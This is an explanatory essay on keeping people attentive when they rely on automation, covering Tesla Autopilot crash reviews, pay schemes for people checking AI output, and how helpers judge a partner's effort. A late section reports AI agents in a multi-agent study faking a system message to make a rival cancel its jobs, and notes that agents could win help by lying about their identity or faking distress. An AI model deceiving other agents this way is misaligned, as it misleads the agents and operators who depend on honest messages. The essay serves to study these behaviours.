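The U.S. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to be in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, 13 of them fatal. For 109 of these frontal crashes, the agency could determine how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In the 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

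These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for attention, so meeting those criteria doesn't ensure that a driver is attentive. The review can't show how common inattention is, because it leaves out attentive drivers who avoided crashes. NHTSA also didn't rely on a simple comparison of crash rates with other makers' systems, because manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways.

NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded to drivers who did take part. If a driver tried to correct the steering, the wheel resisted and the automated steering then switched off, whereas competing systems paused and resumed by themselves. Autopilot therefore withdrew help from drivers who were making an effort, which the agency thought could discourage them from taking part.

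In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls through a software update, although it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, according to AutoInformed. Four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes as grounds for concern and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who want to look away are presumably the least likely to opt in.

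### Ratings and rules since the recall

The United States still has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, called for such standards in 2020. In March 2026, it recommended that regulators require systems that minimise inattention and misuse, and it asked Ford to detect short glances away that add up over time.

In the meantime, safety ratings put some pressure on manufacturers. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many systems failed to check adequately where drivers were looking or gave reminders that were too late or too weak. Many also worked with seat belts unfastened. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that detect repeated short glances away from the road.

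Recent US investigations have dealt more with how the cars drive than with driver attention. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable system that still requires an attentive driver. In March 2026 it stepped up another, into how FSD copes with poor visibility. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a September letter about driver attention from a congressman, who cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. We can't judge from videos posted online how common this is. But one owner who sleeps while FSD drives explained that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," which fits the rest of the evidence on capable helpers.

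The letter also objected to a message that encouraged drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car had identified them as drowsy. This is the reverse of a lockout, because the car offers more help as the driver's effort falls, like the rehabilitation robot that guided weak legs more firmly. A drowsy driver may well stay in lane better with help, but the car still needs someone who can take over, and the message encourages the drivers least able to do that to rely on the car.

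The Dutch regulator approved FSD for public roads in April 2026, on condition that drivers first complete a tutorial and pass a quiz. Five other EU countries accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. Popa reports that the Dutch assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how well the driver monitoring performed.

### Taking help away from someone who isn't looking

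When the robotic arm reduced its support, a patient's hand sagged by a centimetre or two. A car that stops steering can leave its lane within seconds, and a driver who has stopped paying attention is the least ready to correct it. In its detailed review, NHTSA found 55 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident while the cruise control kept the car at speed. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. A driver who doesn't know that the steering has stopped would be in the same danger if the car had withdrawn it as a penalty.

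Designers deal with this by slowing the car before withdrawing steering. Most systems keep the car centred in its lane while it slows. Where there is a lockout, it typically takes effect after the driver has resumed control, so it penalises someone who is awake and holding the wheel. Slowing down is also risky, because a car crawling along a motorway is close to being the kind of obstacle that both Fords hit, so some cars also call for help.

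The whole sequence is slow compared with most emergencies. When Autopilot's warnings escalated, the first two stages lasted about 16 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel 500 metres. In 90 of the 109 crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard had been visible for less than ten seconds. Escalating warnings can rarely prevent a crash once the hazard has appeared, so they have to work by changing drivers' habits beforehand. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the warnings earlier, escalating them faster and taking account of how often each driver has needed them, but note that nobody has yet tested whether this would help.

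A lockout makes most sense for drivers who could pay attention but choose not to. Someone who is falling asleep can't stay alert just because the car requires it, and a lockout would leave that person to steer without assistance. The Ford's camera software was not designed to recognise drowsiness. A separate feature monitored the driver's steering for signs of it, so it didn't work while BlueCruise was steering.

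### Warnings to people already holding the wheel

Many of Autopilot's warnings went to drivers who were following Tesla's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel. The driver already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage warnings where the video was clear enough to tell, and in eight of the nine lockouts that the researchers could check. A hand resting on the wheel without turning it may apply too little force for the sensor to detect. Some of these drivers may still not have been paying attention.

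Even a mild false alarm can distract drivers. During first-stage warnings, the share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mostly because they looked at the car's display instead. Over an average warning of three seconds, that is about 0.6 seconds less looking at the road. Repeated warnings like these may also teach drivers to nudge the wheel automatically, which clears the message whether or not they are watching the traffic.

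Cameras also produce false alarms. The IIHS researchers could not tell where drivers were looking in nearly a third of first-stage warnings, often because of darkness or sunglasses, even though they could study the video at leisure. When the camera cannot tell where a driver is looking, a system that assumes inattention will penalize careful drivers, while one that assumes attention will miss careless ones.

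Drivers who are tired of false alarms can stop using the feature. The Volvo drivers used automation somewhat less in the second half of their month, though Reagan and colleagues did not link this to the warnings. In earlier research, regular users found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse, so mistaken lockouts are probably the most likely to discourage use. Mueller and colleagues regard partial automation as a convenience whose safety benefits remain unproven, so an able driver who gives it up may lose little besides comfort. In the Ford, however, the camera monitors gaze only while BlueCruise is on, so a driver who switches it off and keeps looking at a phone no longer gets warnings to look up.

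## Paying people to check an AI that is almost always right

An employer can encourage effort by paying for it, rather than by taking help away, as some cars do when they lock inattentive drivers out of driver assistance. This suits jobs in which a person checks an AI's output, such as labelling images or reviewing documents, because someone already pays the checker. But the employer usually sees only the finished work, not the effort behind it, so it has to decide what to base the pay on.

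### Why paying for correct answers gets expensive

An employer who pays for accuracy must pay more to keep a checker attentive as the AI gets better. Hamsa Bastani, whose team tested GPT Tutor, and Gérard Cachon described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends their result to a much wider range of pay rules.

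The earlier model, in which a task succeeds if either party does, shows why checking costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. The AI is now wrong with probability p, and the employer pays the checker R for each correct answer. The checker's effort e is again the chance of catching an error and costs the checker e²/2, so the checker's best effort is e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, the employer must pay 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

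Nearly all of this money pays for answers the AI got right by itself. At a 1% error rate, a checker who never looks earns 49.50 per task on average. A checker who makes an effort of 0.5 earns 49.75, but after subtracting an effort cost of 0.125, is only 0.125 better off. That effort prevents one error in every 200 tasks, so the employer pays almost 10,000 for each error prevented.

Few employers would pay that. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a rational firm may delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one. Dell'Acqua also suggested the last option for recruiters.

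The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks overall, but all its errors fall within a tenth of the tasks, which it can flag in advance. The error rate among flagged tasks is then 10%, so the employer can pay 5 per correct answer on those and nothing extra on the rest. The checker catches as many errors as before for about a hundredth of the money. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) takes a similar approach, choosing which cases to automate and which to give to people with AI assistance. In its online fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI was confident. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but it means confident errors go uncaught.

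The formula also implies that paying for accuracy can work when the AI is often wrong, but the evidence is mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and gave more correct answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for correct ratings did not raise the overall accuracy of people working with an AI, though it seemed to help on harder items (p = .049).

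### Whether a cleverer pay rule would help

Yin and colleagues prove two results about pay that depends only on which answers are correct. If each correct answer adds a fixed amount (linear pay), the expected pay needed to keep effort above a given level is at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. This assumes the checker cares only about average earnings. Random spot checks don't help, because an employer that checks one answer in twenty has to pay twenty times as much for each correct answer it checks.

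The second result covers any rule that pays more for better accuracy, including bonuses for reaching a target. To keep effort up, pay must rise with the accuracy x at a rate of at least C/(1 − x). Adding up these increases as x approaches 1 gives a lower bound of C log(1/p) for the same kind of checker. This bound also grows without limit, but far more slowly than the first. Making errors ten times rarer multiplies the first bound by ten but adds only a fixed amount to the second.

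However, the proof of the second result requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can design a rule for it and avoid the bound. Suppose the error rate is 1% and the employer pays only a bonus of about 82 for each batch of 100 tasks without a mistake. The checker's best effort is again 0.5. A batch is perfect about 61% of the time, so the expected pay is about 0.50 per task instead of 49.75. If errors are rarer, the employer can use longer batches and keep the pay per task about the same.

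Batches have drawbacks too. The employer must know whether every answer in the batch is correct, which is often what it hired the checker to find out. Even a checker who makes the intended effort goes unpaid for nearly four batches in ten. At an error rate of 0.01%, a batch would contain 10,000 tasks, and few people would work that long for a single uncertain payment.

Both results also assume that pay can't fall below zero. At an error rate of 1%, a fine of 50 for each missed error would produce the same effort and cost the checker only 0.25 per task on average. The threat of dismissal or a malpractice claim works in much the same way. But a checker making the intended effort still misses half the errors, so the fines would often fall on people who had tried.

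### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for the checker to find. The employer picks a small share ρ of tasks at random, makes the AI give a wrong answer on them, and pays a bonus b whenever the checker corrects one. The checker knows this but can't tell which tasks were picked. Each extra unit of effort earns an expected bonus of ρb, so the checker chooses e = ρb. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 10, effort is 0.5. The checker finds half the planted errors, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task, whatever the AI's accuracy.

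The table compares this with the other schemes, all set to bring out an effort of 0.5.

| AI's error rate | Expected pay per task, fixed sum per correct answer | Expected pay per task, perfect-batch bonus | Expected bonus per task, planted errors | Planted-error bonuses paid per real error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 499.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 526 |

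Planted errors stop attention from becoming more expensive, but the same attention catches fewer real errors as the AI improves, as the last column shows. If an uncorrected error does damage worth L, effort is worth its burden only up to e = pL, where p is the error rate. For L = 50, that limit is 0.5 at an error rate of 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. An employer that kept effort at 0.5 as the AI improved would be paying for checking that was no longer worthwhile, unless the remaining errors were more damaging.

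The employer can plant errors by altering correct AI answers, which is easy to do in large numbers, or by reusing past tasks on which the AI was wrong and someone corrected it. Reused errors look more natural, but the employer needs a stock of them.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated workers. One task was to estimate from survey data how many Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election. Another was to estimate how strongly two properties of proteins were related. The scheme also chose which items to send for labelling. It cost about 80% less than the comparison methods to reach the same precision in the survey task, and about 70% less in the protein task.

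These savings show what the scheme could achieve if workers behaved as the formula predicts. It also did better than the other methods when the simulated workers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly to the bonus as the employer expected. But each case involved estimating an average or a relationship, and the method corrects statistically for the errors that workers miss, which doesn't help an employer that needs each individual answer to be right.

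The simulated workers also had fewer options than real ones, since they could only accept the AI's answer or correct a genuine error. The survey labels had two possible values, so a real worker could reverse every AI answer without looking and collect every bonus. With the numbers above, this would earn 0.50 per task, while an honest worker would net 0.125 after the effort cost. So the employer would also have to include tasks on which it knows the AI is right, and deduct money when a worker changes those answers.

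### Planted targets with real people

Experiments on visual search suggest that planted errors can help even without a bonus. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only a tenth of the ordinary displays. The researchers added displays that always contained a T, either scattered among the ordinary ones or in a separate block, and showed the students afterwards where the T had been. Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the share of targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

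The students took part for course credit, so earning more can't explain the improvement. Becker and colleagues attribute it to the targets seeming more common. Similarly, the students in the circuit board experiment may have missed defects because they hardly ever saw an unmarked one. Planting errors could have helped them even if they were already trying as hard as they could.

When 67 students searched for both Ts and Os, and all the planted targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often, but did not examine more of each display.

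Yin and colleagues' model treats effort as a single quantity, with any given level making a checker equally likely to catch a planted error and a real one. If checkers instead learn what planted errors look like, they may miss the AI's new kinds of mistake and still earn every bonus. Planting the AI's own past errors reduces this risk, but an updated AI may make different ones.

Airports have used planted targets for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and give the screener immediate feedback. At many airports, a screener who finds too few of these has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work. These airports therefore penalise poor results instead of paying for good ones.

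The inserted threats don't always look real. When 51 screeners rated 600 of these images from one airport, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers tested 83 other screeners and found that threats at odd angles were easier to spot. They estimate that the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of inserted threats instead of 11.7% if none had been at odd angles, so the odd angles inflate their scores only slightly.

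Recognisable errors also weaken the incentive to check everything else. Suppose checkers can spot one in six planted errors at a glance. The chance that any other task contains a planted error then falls from 5% to 4.2%, and the checker's effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.42. If checkers could spot every planted error at a glance, they would have no reason to make any effort on ordinary tasks.

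### What planting errors costs

If an AI is wrong on 1% of tasks and the employer plants errors in 5% of them, a checker who reviews 1,000 tasks will see 50 planted errors and about nine or ten real ones. The employer already has the answers to the 50 planted tasks, so a twentieth of the work produces nothing new. The employer must also restore the right answer wherever the checker missed a planted error. If the checker misses half of them, failing to do this would add 25 mistakes to the employer's own results. Restoring the answers is simple in a file of labels but harder in a hospital, where someone might act on a planted error before anyone withdraws it.

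An AI that is deliberately wrong may also lose its partner's trust. The checker sees an AI that is wrong on about 6% of tasks instead of 1%, and may start to doubt its correct answers too. The model assumes that checking never makes a correct answer wrong, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters rejected about 15% of a perfect algorithm's recommendations. Checking would do more harm than good if the checker changed just 1% of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones, because this would add about nine errors to the 950 ordinary tasks, while an effort of 0.5 would remove about five.

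Hiding the scheme would not avoid this, because the bonus changes checkers' behaviour only if they know some errors are planted. An employer can at least explain that it planted the errors and that the AI's ordinary answers are as reliable as before.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested a different reward, a bonus for solving a task correctly without accepting the AI's answer. The bonus is meant to offset the effort of thinking. Suppose being right is worth 1 more than being wrong, and the effort of solving the task oneself is as bad as losing 0.1. Someone who would be right 85% of the time should still accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, because the extra five percentage points are worth only 0.05, less than the effort. A bonus equal to the value of the effort divided by the person's own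 chance of being right, here about 0.12, removes this bias toward accepting the AI's answer.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, then chose whether to accept that answer or pick one themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for each correct answer they had picked themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, but its bonus was 6 pence and available only when the AI was not confident. Nobody could earn more than £1.80.

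| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often. Holstein and colleagues also report that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the flat one reduced it, both with p < .001, but the evidence for this is much weaker than it looks. They estimate that the targeted bonus raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. Their method of weighting participants probably treated the sample as far larger than it was. With the actual sample size, even the seven-point gain on photographs where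 people usually beat the AI could be due to chance.

People with the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer photographs. Multiplying average accuracy by the number finished gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 without a bonus and 17 with the flat bonus. If speed matters as much as accuracy, the targeted bonus may have made performance slightly worse.

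Both bonuses also discouraged people from taking good advice. On photographs where the AI usually did better than people, participants accepted its answer 73% of the time without a bonus, 52% with the targeted bonus and 30% with the flat one. Some said they answered for themselves even when they agreed with the AI, just to collect the money. People with the flat bonus often turned down the AI's answer and then entered the same one, though many of them may have reached it independently.

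This bonus pays for a visible act, so a checker can earn it with a show of effort. The sensors that checked for a hand on the steering wheel had the same weakness. A show of effort is less likely to pass a test that uses planted errors, because the checker has to find them.

The bonus for planted errors still depends on catching them, and some people catch fewer than others with the same effort. Suppose a second checker has only half the first checker's chance of catching an error at any given effort. With ρ = 0.05 and b = 10, this person makes an effort of 0.25, catches one error in eight and earns a quarter of the first checker's bonus. In a model by Vishnoi (2026) of workers who can delegate tasks to an AI and verify its output, even a tiny difference in the ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. But the weaker checker keeps the AI's help and any basic pay, and so loses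 less than a partner whose helper withdraws.

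## Telling unwilling from unable, and the cost of mistakes

The weaker checker in the last example would catch only as many planted errors as a more skilled checker making half the effort. An employer who saw only the scores couldn't tell which was trying harder, and any helper that judges its partner by results has the same problem. The helper can't work out effort from output without knowing the partner's ability, and it usually has to guess both from the same few results.

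### Strength, effort and force

Yang Xiang, Samuel Gershman, Tobias Gerstenberg and their colleagues have studied how people make such judgements, using an imaginary game show in which contestants lift boxes. A contestant's strength is the most force they can exert, and their effort is the fraction of that strength they use, so

force = strength × effort.

A force of 2 may come from a contestant with a strength of 10 making 20% effort, or from one with a strength of 2 making full effort.

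In *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks* (2023), Xiang, Landy and colleagues showed people all three numbers for pairs of contestants and asked how much credit or blame each deserved. When both contestants had exerted the same force, people gave more credit for a success to the weaker one, who had tried harder, and more blame for a failure to the stronger one. When both had tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, even if one had exerted less force.

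The model that best predicted these answers combines the contestant's effort with how easily that contestant, rather than their partner, could have changed the result. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a strength of 5 and make efforts of 20% and 60%. Together they exert a force of 4 and fail to lift a box that needs 5. Ann could have closed the gap with an effort of 40%, while Ben would have needed 80%. If the model replaces Ann's effort with a higher one chosen at random, they lift the box about three times in four, compared with about half the time if it replaces Ben's. The model therefore assigns Ann more blame, both because she made less effort and because she could more easily have changed the result.

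A helper should consider a partner's strength as well as their effort. Someone with a strength of 2 can't lift the box alone however hard they try, so withdrawing help to make them try harder won't get it lifted.

People also seem to reward effort. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2025) asked 360 people to give bonuses to similar contestants, and effort predicted the bonuses better than strength or force did.

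Language models given the same scenarios answered differently from people. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged contestants mainly by how much force they exerted. The models assigned about equal blame to a weak contestant who had tried as hard as possible and a strong one who had held back, although the prompt stated how hard each had tried. A follow-up with ten models, *Actual or counterfactual?*, found that most still judged by force. They differed from people mainly in how they explained failures, which are the cases where a partner needs help. Larger models came closer to people's judgements. All ten date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

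### Guessing from a few results

People don't normally see a partner's strength and effort as numbers, so Xiang, Vélez and Gershman (2023), in *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence*, hid both from participants. Zimmerman (2025) describes the procedure in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Xiang, Vélez & Gershman (2023, JEP:G)*. Fifty participants watched pairs of contestants try to lift a box, alone in two rounds and together in a third. They saw only whether each attempt succeeded, and they knew that the reward for lifting the box doubled after the first round. Even when both contestants had failed alone twice, participants gave them some chance of succeeding together. A model that estimates strength and effort jointly predicted this better than the alternative models did.

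But the participants judged a contestant's effort only after a successful lift, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can judge the effort of someone who failed.

The doubled reward suggests that a helper might learn more by offering a higher reward after a failure. Suppose half of the contestants who fail are strong enough to lift the box, and a higher reward gets 70% of those to do it. A contestant who then succeeds was evidently able all along. Of those who fail again, only 23% are able, compared with 50% of those who failed the first time. If the reward had stayed the same, the able contestants might have held back again, and the helper would have learned little from a second failure.

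Artificial agents have to make similar estimates. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) is part of research on agents that must cooperate with partners they have not trained with. If an agent estimates ability from past results alone, it will underrate a partner who has been holding back. It may then offer more help, which gives the partner more reason to hold back, and the next estimate will be lower.

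Estimates of a partner's ability also go out of date. *Optimizing competence in the service of collaboration* points out that people get better at a job the more often they do it. A helper that relies on last month's results may therefore treat a partner who has improved as still unable to do the job.

### When most of the people flagged were trying

Suppose a detector flags 90% of partners who idle by choice, but also 20% of those who try and fail. Its flags are right more often when idlers make up a larger share of the partners who are doing poorly.

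| Idling, out of 1,000 who struggle | Idlers flagged | Triers flagged | Share of flagged partners who were trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| 182 | 164 | 164 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 100 | 18% |

If only 100 are idling, the detector flags 270 partners, two thirds of whom are trying. Most flags are correct only when more than about 18% of struggling partners are idling. If a helper tests its detector on a group with many idlers and then uses it on a group with few, a much larger share of its flags will be wrong than in the test.

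A successful rule also makes its flags less reliable. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 partners are idling, and the threat of losing help gets 400 of them to work. They succeed and leave the struggling group. The detector now flags 90 of the 100 remaining idlers and the same 100 triers, so the share of flagged partners who were trying rises from 18% to 53%. The rule wrongly flags no more people than before, but someone who looked only at the flagged cases might think it had got worse.

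The harm also depends on what happens to flagged partners. In the game used to explain the Samaritan's dilemma, an able partner gains 1 by idling instead of working, and a partner who cannot work loses 4 if the helper refuses. If a flag meant complete refusal, partners who try and fail would lose 0.8 on average, since the detector flags a fifth of them. But because the detector catches 90% of idlers, a penalty of just over 1.1 per flag is enough to make idling a bad choice. With that penalty, partners who try and fail lose only about 0.22 on average. For 900 such partners, the total loss falls from 720 to about 200.

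A weaker detector needs a heavier penalty. If it caught only 30% of idlers, the penalty per flag would have to exceed 3.3, and those who try and fail would lose 0.67 on average.

### Five rules for giving help

A helper doesn't have to detect idling at all. The table compares five rules, some of which need no information about effort.

| Rule | What the helper must observe | Whom the rule fails | How a partner could exploit it |
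|---|---|---|---|
| Help always | That the partner wants help | Partners who need practice, and people who rely on them to stay alert | Stop trying |
| Cap the help | How much help it has given | Partners who need more than the cap | Get the rest from another helper or a second account |
| Fade with success | Results over time | Partners whom repeated errors discourage or endanger | Keep results poor |
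| Require an attempt first | That the partner did something | Partners who can't start without an example | Make a token attempt |
| Match observed effort | A sign of effort | Partners whose effort doesn't show | Produce the sign without the effort |

Suppose two partners, Sam and Will, each exert a force of 2 on a box that needs 10, so each is 8 short. Sam has a strength of 10 and is barely trying, while Will has a strength of 2 and can do no more.

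A helper that always helps gives each of them 8, and both boxes go up. Sam has no reason to try harder. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that current AI tutors lean towards this rule. It compared language models with people as teachers of code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave hints.

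If the helper caps its help at 5, neither box goes up at first. Sam can lift his by raising his effort to 50%, but Will can never lift his. A cap makes most sense when the helper's time is scarce and partners have roughly similar needs, because those who are trying then lose little help.

If help fades with success, as with the robotic arm, both boxes sag a little. Sam lifts more if he wants his box to stay up. If he doesn't care, he keeps most of his help, as Will does.

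If the rule requires an attempt, both get 8, because both have already made one. The rule would have to specify what counts as a serious attempt, which brings back the problem of judging effort.

Matching help to effort looks the fairest, but the helper would have to know how strong each man is. If it did, it could multiply the missing 8 by each man's effort, which would give Will all 8 and Sam only 1.6. If it instead took a force of 2 out of 10 as 20% effort, it would give each of them 1.6. Will would then have 3.6 of the 10 he needs and, unlike Sam, could not add more force himself.

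### Feigned effort and feigned need

Each rule gives a partner who knows it something to fake. In the Samaritan game, an able partner who gets help receives 4 by idling and 3 by working. If a show of effort takes only 0.3 off the partner's payoff, faking is worth 3.7, so the partner fakes. For example, a pupil might type a random number before asking for the answer. If the helper caught a faker and refused all help 20% of the time, faking would be worth 2.9, slightly less than working. Asking for something hard to produce without doing the work, such as a half-finished solution, also helps, though a pupil could get one from another chatbot.

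A partner can fake need by failing on purpose, and will get more help this way under any rule that gives more to those who do worse. Pride discourages this in people, because most would rather look able and often go to some trouble to do so. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping* (Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg, 2026) studies people who put an obstacle in their own way, such as staying up late before an exam, so that a failure is weaker evidence about their ability.

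Their 400 participants judged contestants in an imaginary quiz. Each contestant answered 20 questions and needed eight correct answers to pass, but for some contestants only ten randomly chosen answers counted. Participants who believed the contestants had no say in this gave those who failed on ten answers a competence rating of about 35 out of 100, compared with 17 or 18 for those who failed on all 20. The participants then learned that the contestants had chosen how many answers would count. They lowered their ratings of those who had chosen ten and failed, but only by 3 points in one experiment and 7 in the other. Each rating scale started at the person's earlier answer, which may have kept the changes small. Even so, people who know that an excuse may be strategic seem to keep giving it considerable weight.

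Participants also played the role of the contestants. When they wanted to look competent, they handicapped themselves mostly if their contestant was very weak or very strong, in which case the handicap was unlikely to change the result. By the same reasoning, if a helper guarantees the result, its partner may find excuses more attractive, because the partner can hold back without failing.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Cracking the code of why, when some choose to self-handicap* (2025), Xiang said that people can reliably infer someone's competence from one or two events. But contestants in the quiz had to answer all 20 questions whatever they chose, so the judges didn't have to allow for low effort, whereas a helper usually does.

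A second chance protects many partners who are trying. If the helper acts only after two flags in a row, and the detector's errors are independent, it acts against 81 of 100 idlers and 36 of 900 triers. The share of its actions that are mistakes falls from 67% with one flag to 31% with two. But a partner who knows that only two flags in a row count can idle every other time and never lose any help. Counting flags over a longer period makes this harder.

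The helper could instead set a small test task that almost anyone can do if they try. How much the test reveals depends on how the helper uses the result. If partners must pass to get help, an idler will make a brief effort, pass, and go back to idling. If those who fail get more help, an able partner has a reason to fail. The helper can weaken that reason by giving those who fail practice instead of the finished answer, much as Ryan Baker's group set extra exercises for pupils who exploited their software. Suppose the practice is tedious for an able partner and lowers the payoff from pretending from 4 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from working. Someone who can't do the task has to practise too, but is more likely to gain from it.

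### What language models respond to when another agent struggles

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 responds to another agent's distress. Claude had a programming task that would take nearly all of its remaining time. It then saw a message from an agent working on a mathematical proof, and could either reply or continue its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message, ran 150 trials with each, and had a smaller model rate the distress in each version from 0 to 3.

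| What the other agent wrote | Rated distress | Claude replied |
|---|---|---|
| Making steady progress | 1 | 1.3% |
| Slower than hoped, but sees a way forward | 1 | 0% |
| Not working after a long while, regrouping | 2 | 0.7% |
| Stuck for hours, frustrated, doubts it can finish | 2 | 94.7% |
| Stuck for hours, exhausted, feels it is failing | 3 | 100% |

Cassel and colleagues conclude that Claude helps much more often when a peer expresses high distress. But the jump from under 1% to 95% came between two messages with the same distress rating. One came from an agent that was regrouping and still had something to try, and the other from an agent that had been stuck for hours, doubted it could finish, and had apparently run out of ideas. Claude may have been responding to the apparent need for help as much as to the distress. Either way, it had only the other agent's word, and an agent that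 had done nothing all day could have sent the same message.

Claude also had just two options in this test, which probably raised the figures. In a more realistic version, five models worked on their own tasks and could read a forum where another agent described its trouble with a very hard proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered to help in 29% of runs, Kimi K3 in 12%, Claude and GPT-5.5 in 3% each, and Grok 4.3 in none. Grok's result is weak evidence about its willingness to help, because it got stuck posting idle status messages and hardly engaged with the forum.

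Complaining more did not reliably bring more support. As the struggling agent, Grok posted 6,730 messages in 80 runs with other models but received comfort or praise in only one run. One Gemini agent treated the stream of updates as a disturbance and reported it to its operator.

Claude's willingness to help also depended on which model appeared to be asking. In a purchasing task, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of cases when the researchers labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8, but to the real Opus 4.8 in only 15% of cases when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. Claude had rated the two models as about equally capable. An agent that wanted Claude's help might therefore gain more by lying about its identity than by exaggerating its difficulties.

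Some agents did try deception in another task, where they competed for space in a queue of computing jobs. A Gemini agent faked a system message to tell a Kimi agent that the simulation had ended and that it should cancel its jobs. Targets generally recognised that such messages came from the other agent. But a fake command is easier to spot than fake despair, because the target can check where a command came from.

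People, at least, consider why someone is in trouble. PsyPost's *New study explores the psychological dynamics of helping strangers* describes an experiment in which participants ticked up to 100 boxes to show how willing they were to help, so showing more willingness took more work. They ticked more boxes for people whose distress had causes beyond their control. Cassel and colleagues did not test whether the models make this distinction, because none of their messages described an agent that could have solved its problem by trying harder.

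### What watching a partner costs

The five rules need very different amounts of information. A helper that caps its help only has to count what it has given, and one that fades its help as the person succeeds often needs only the results it already has. A helper that matches effort may need to record where people look, how their muscles move or what they type. Such records can also reveal that someone is ill, tired or slower than a colleague, and an employer or insurer might want them for other purposes.

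Being watched can also discourage partners from using good advice, as the *Barriers to AI Adoption* experiment suggests.

Even well-meant attention can cause resentment. In two experiments in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025), 1,332 participants imagined preparing a client presentation with help from ChatGPT or, in some versions, a colleague. They found help more threatening to their sense of competence when they had not asked for it. Those who felt more threatened tended to be less willing to accept the help or use the AI again. Whether the AI only offered help or went ahead on its own made no significant difference. These were imagined situations, and people might get used to such offers. Still, a helper that steps in when it sees someone struggling implies that the person can't cope. The experiments did not cover withdrawing help, which implies that the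 person isn't trying. If that accusation is false, it could well cause more resentment than an unwanted offer.

Waiting for the partner to ask avoids unwanted offers, but it leaves out people who need help and don't ask, like many of the pupils in Tennessee.

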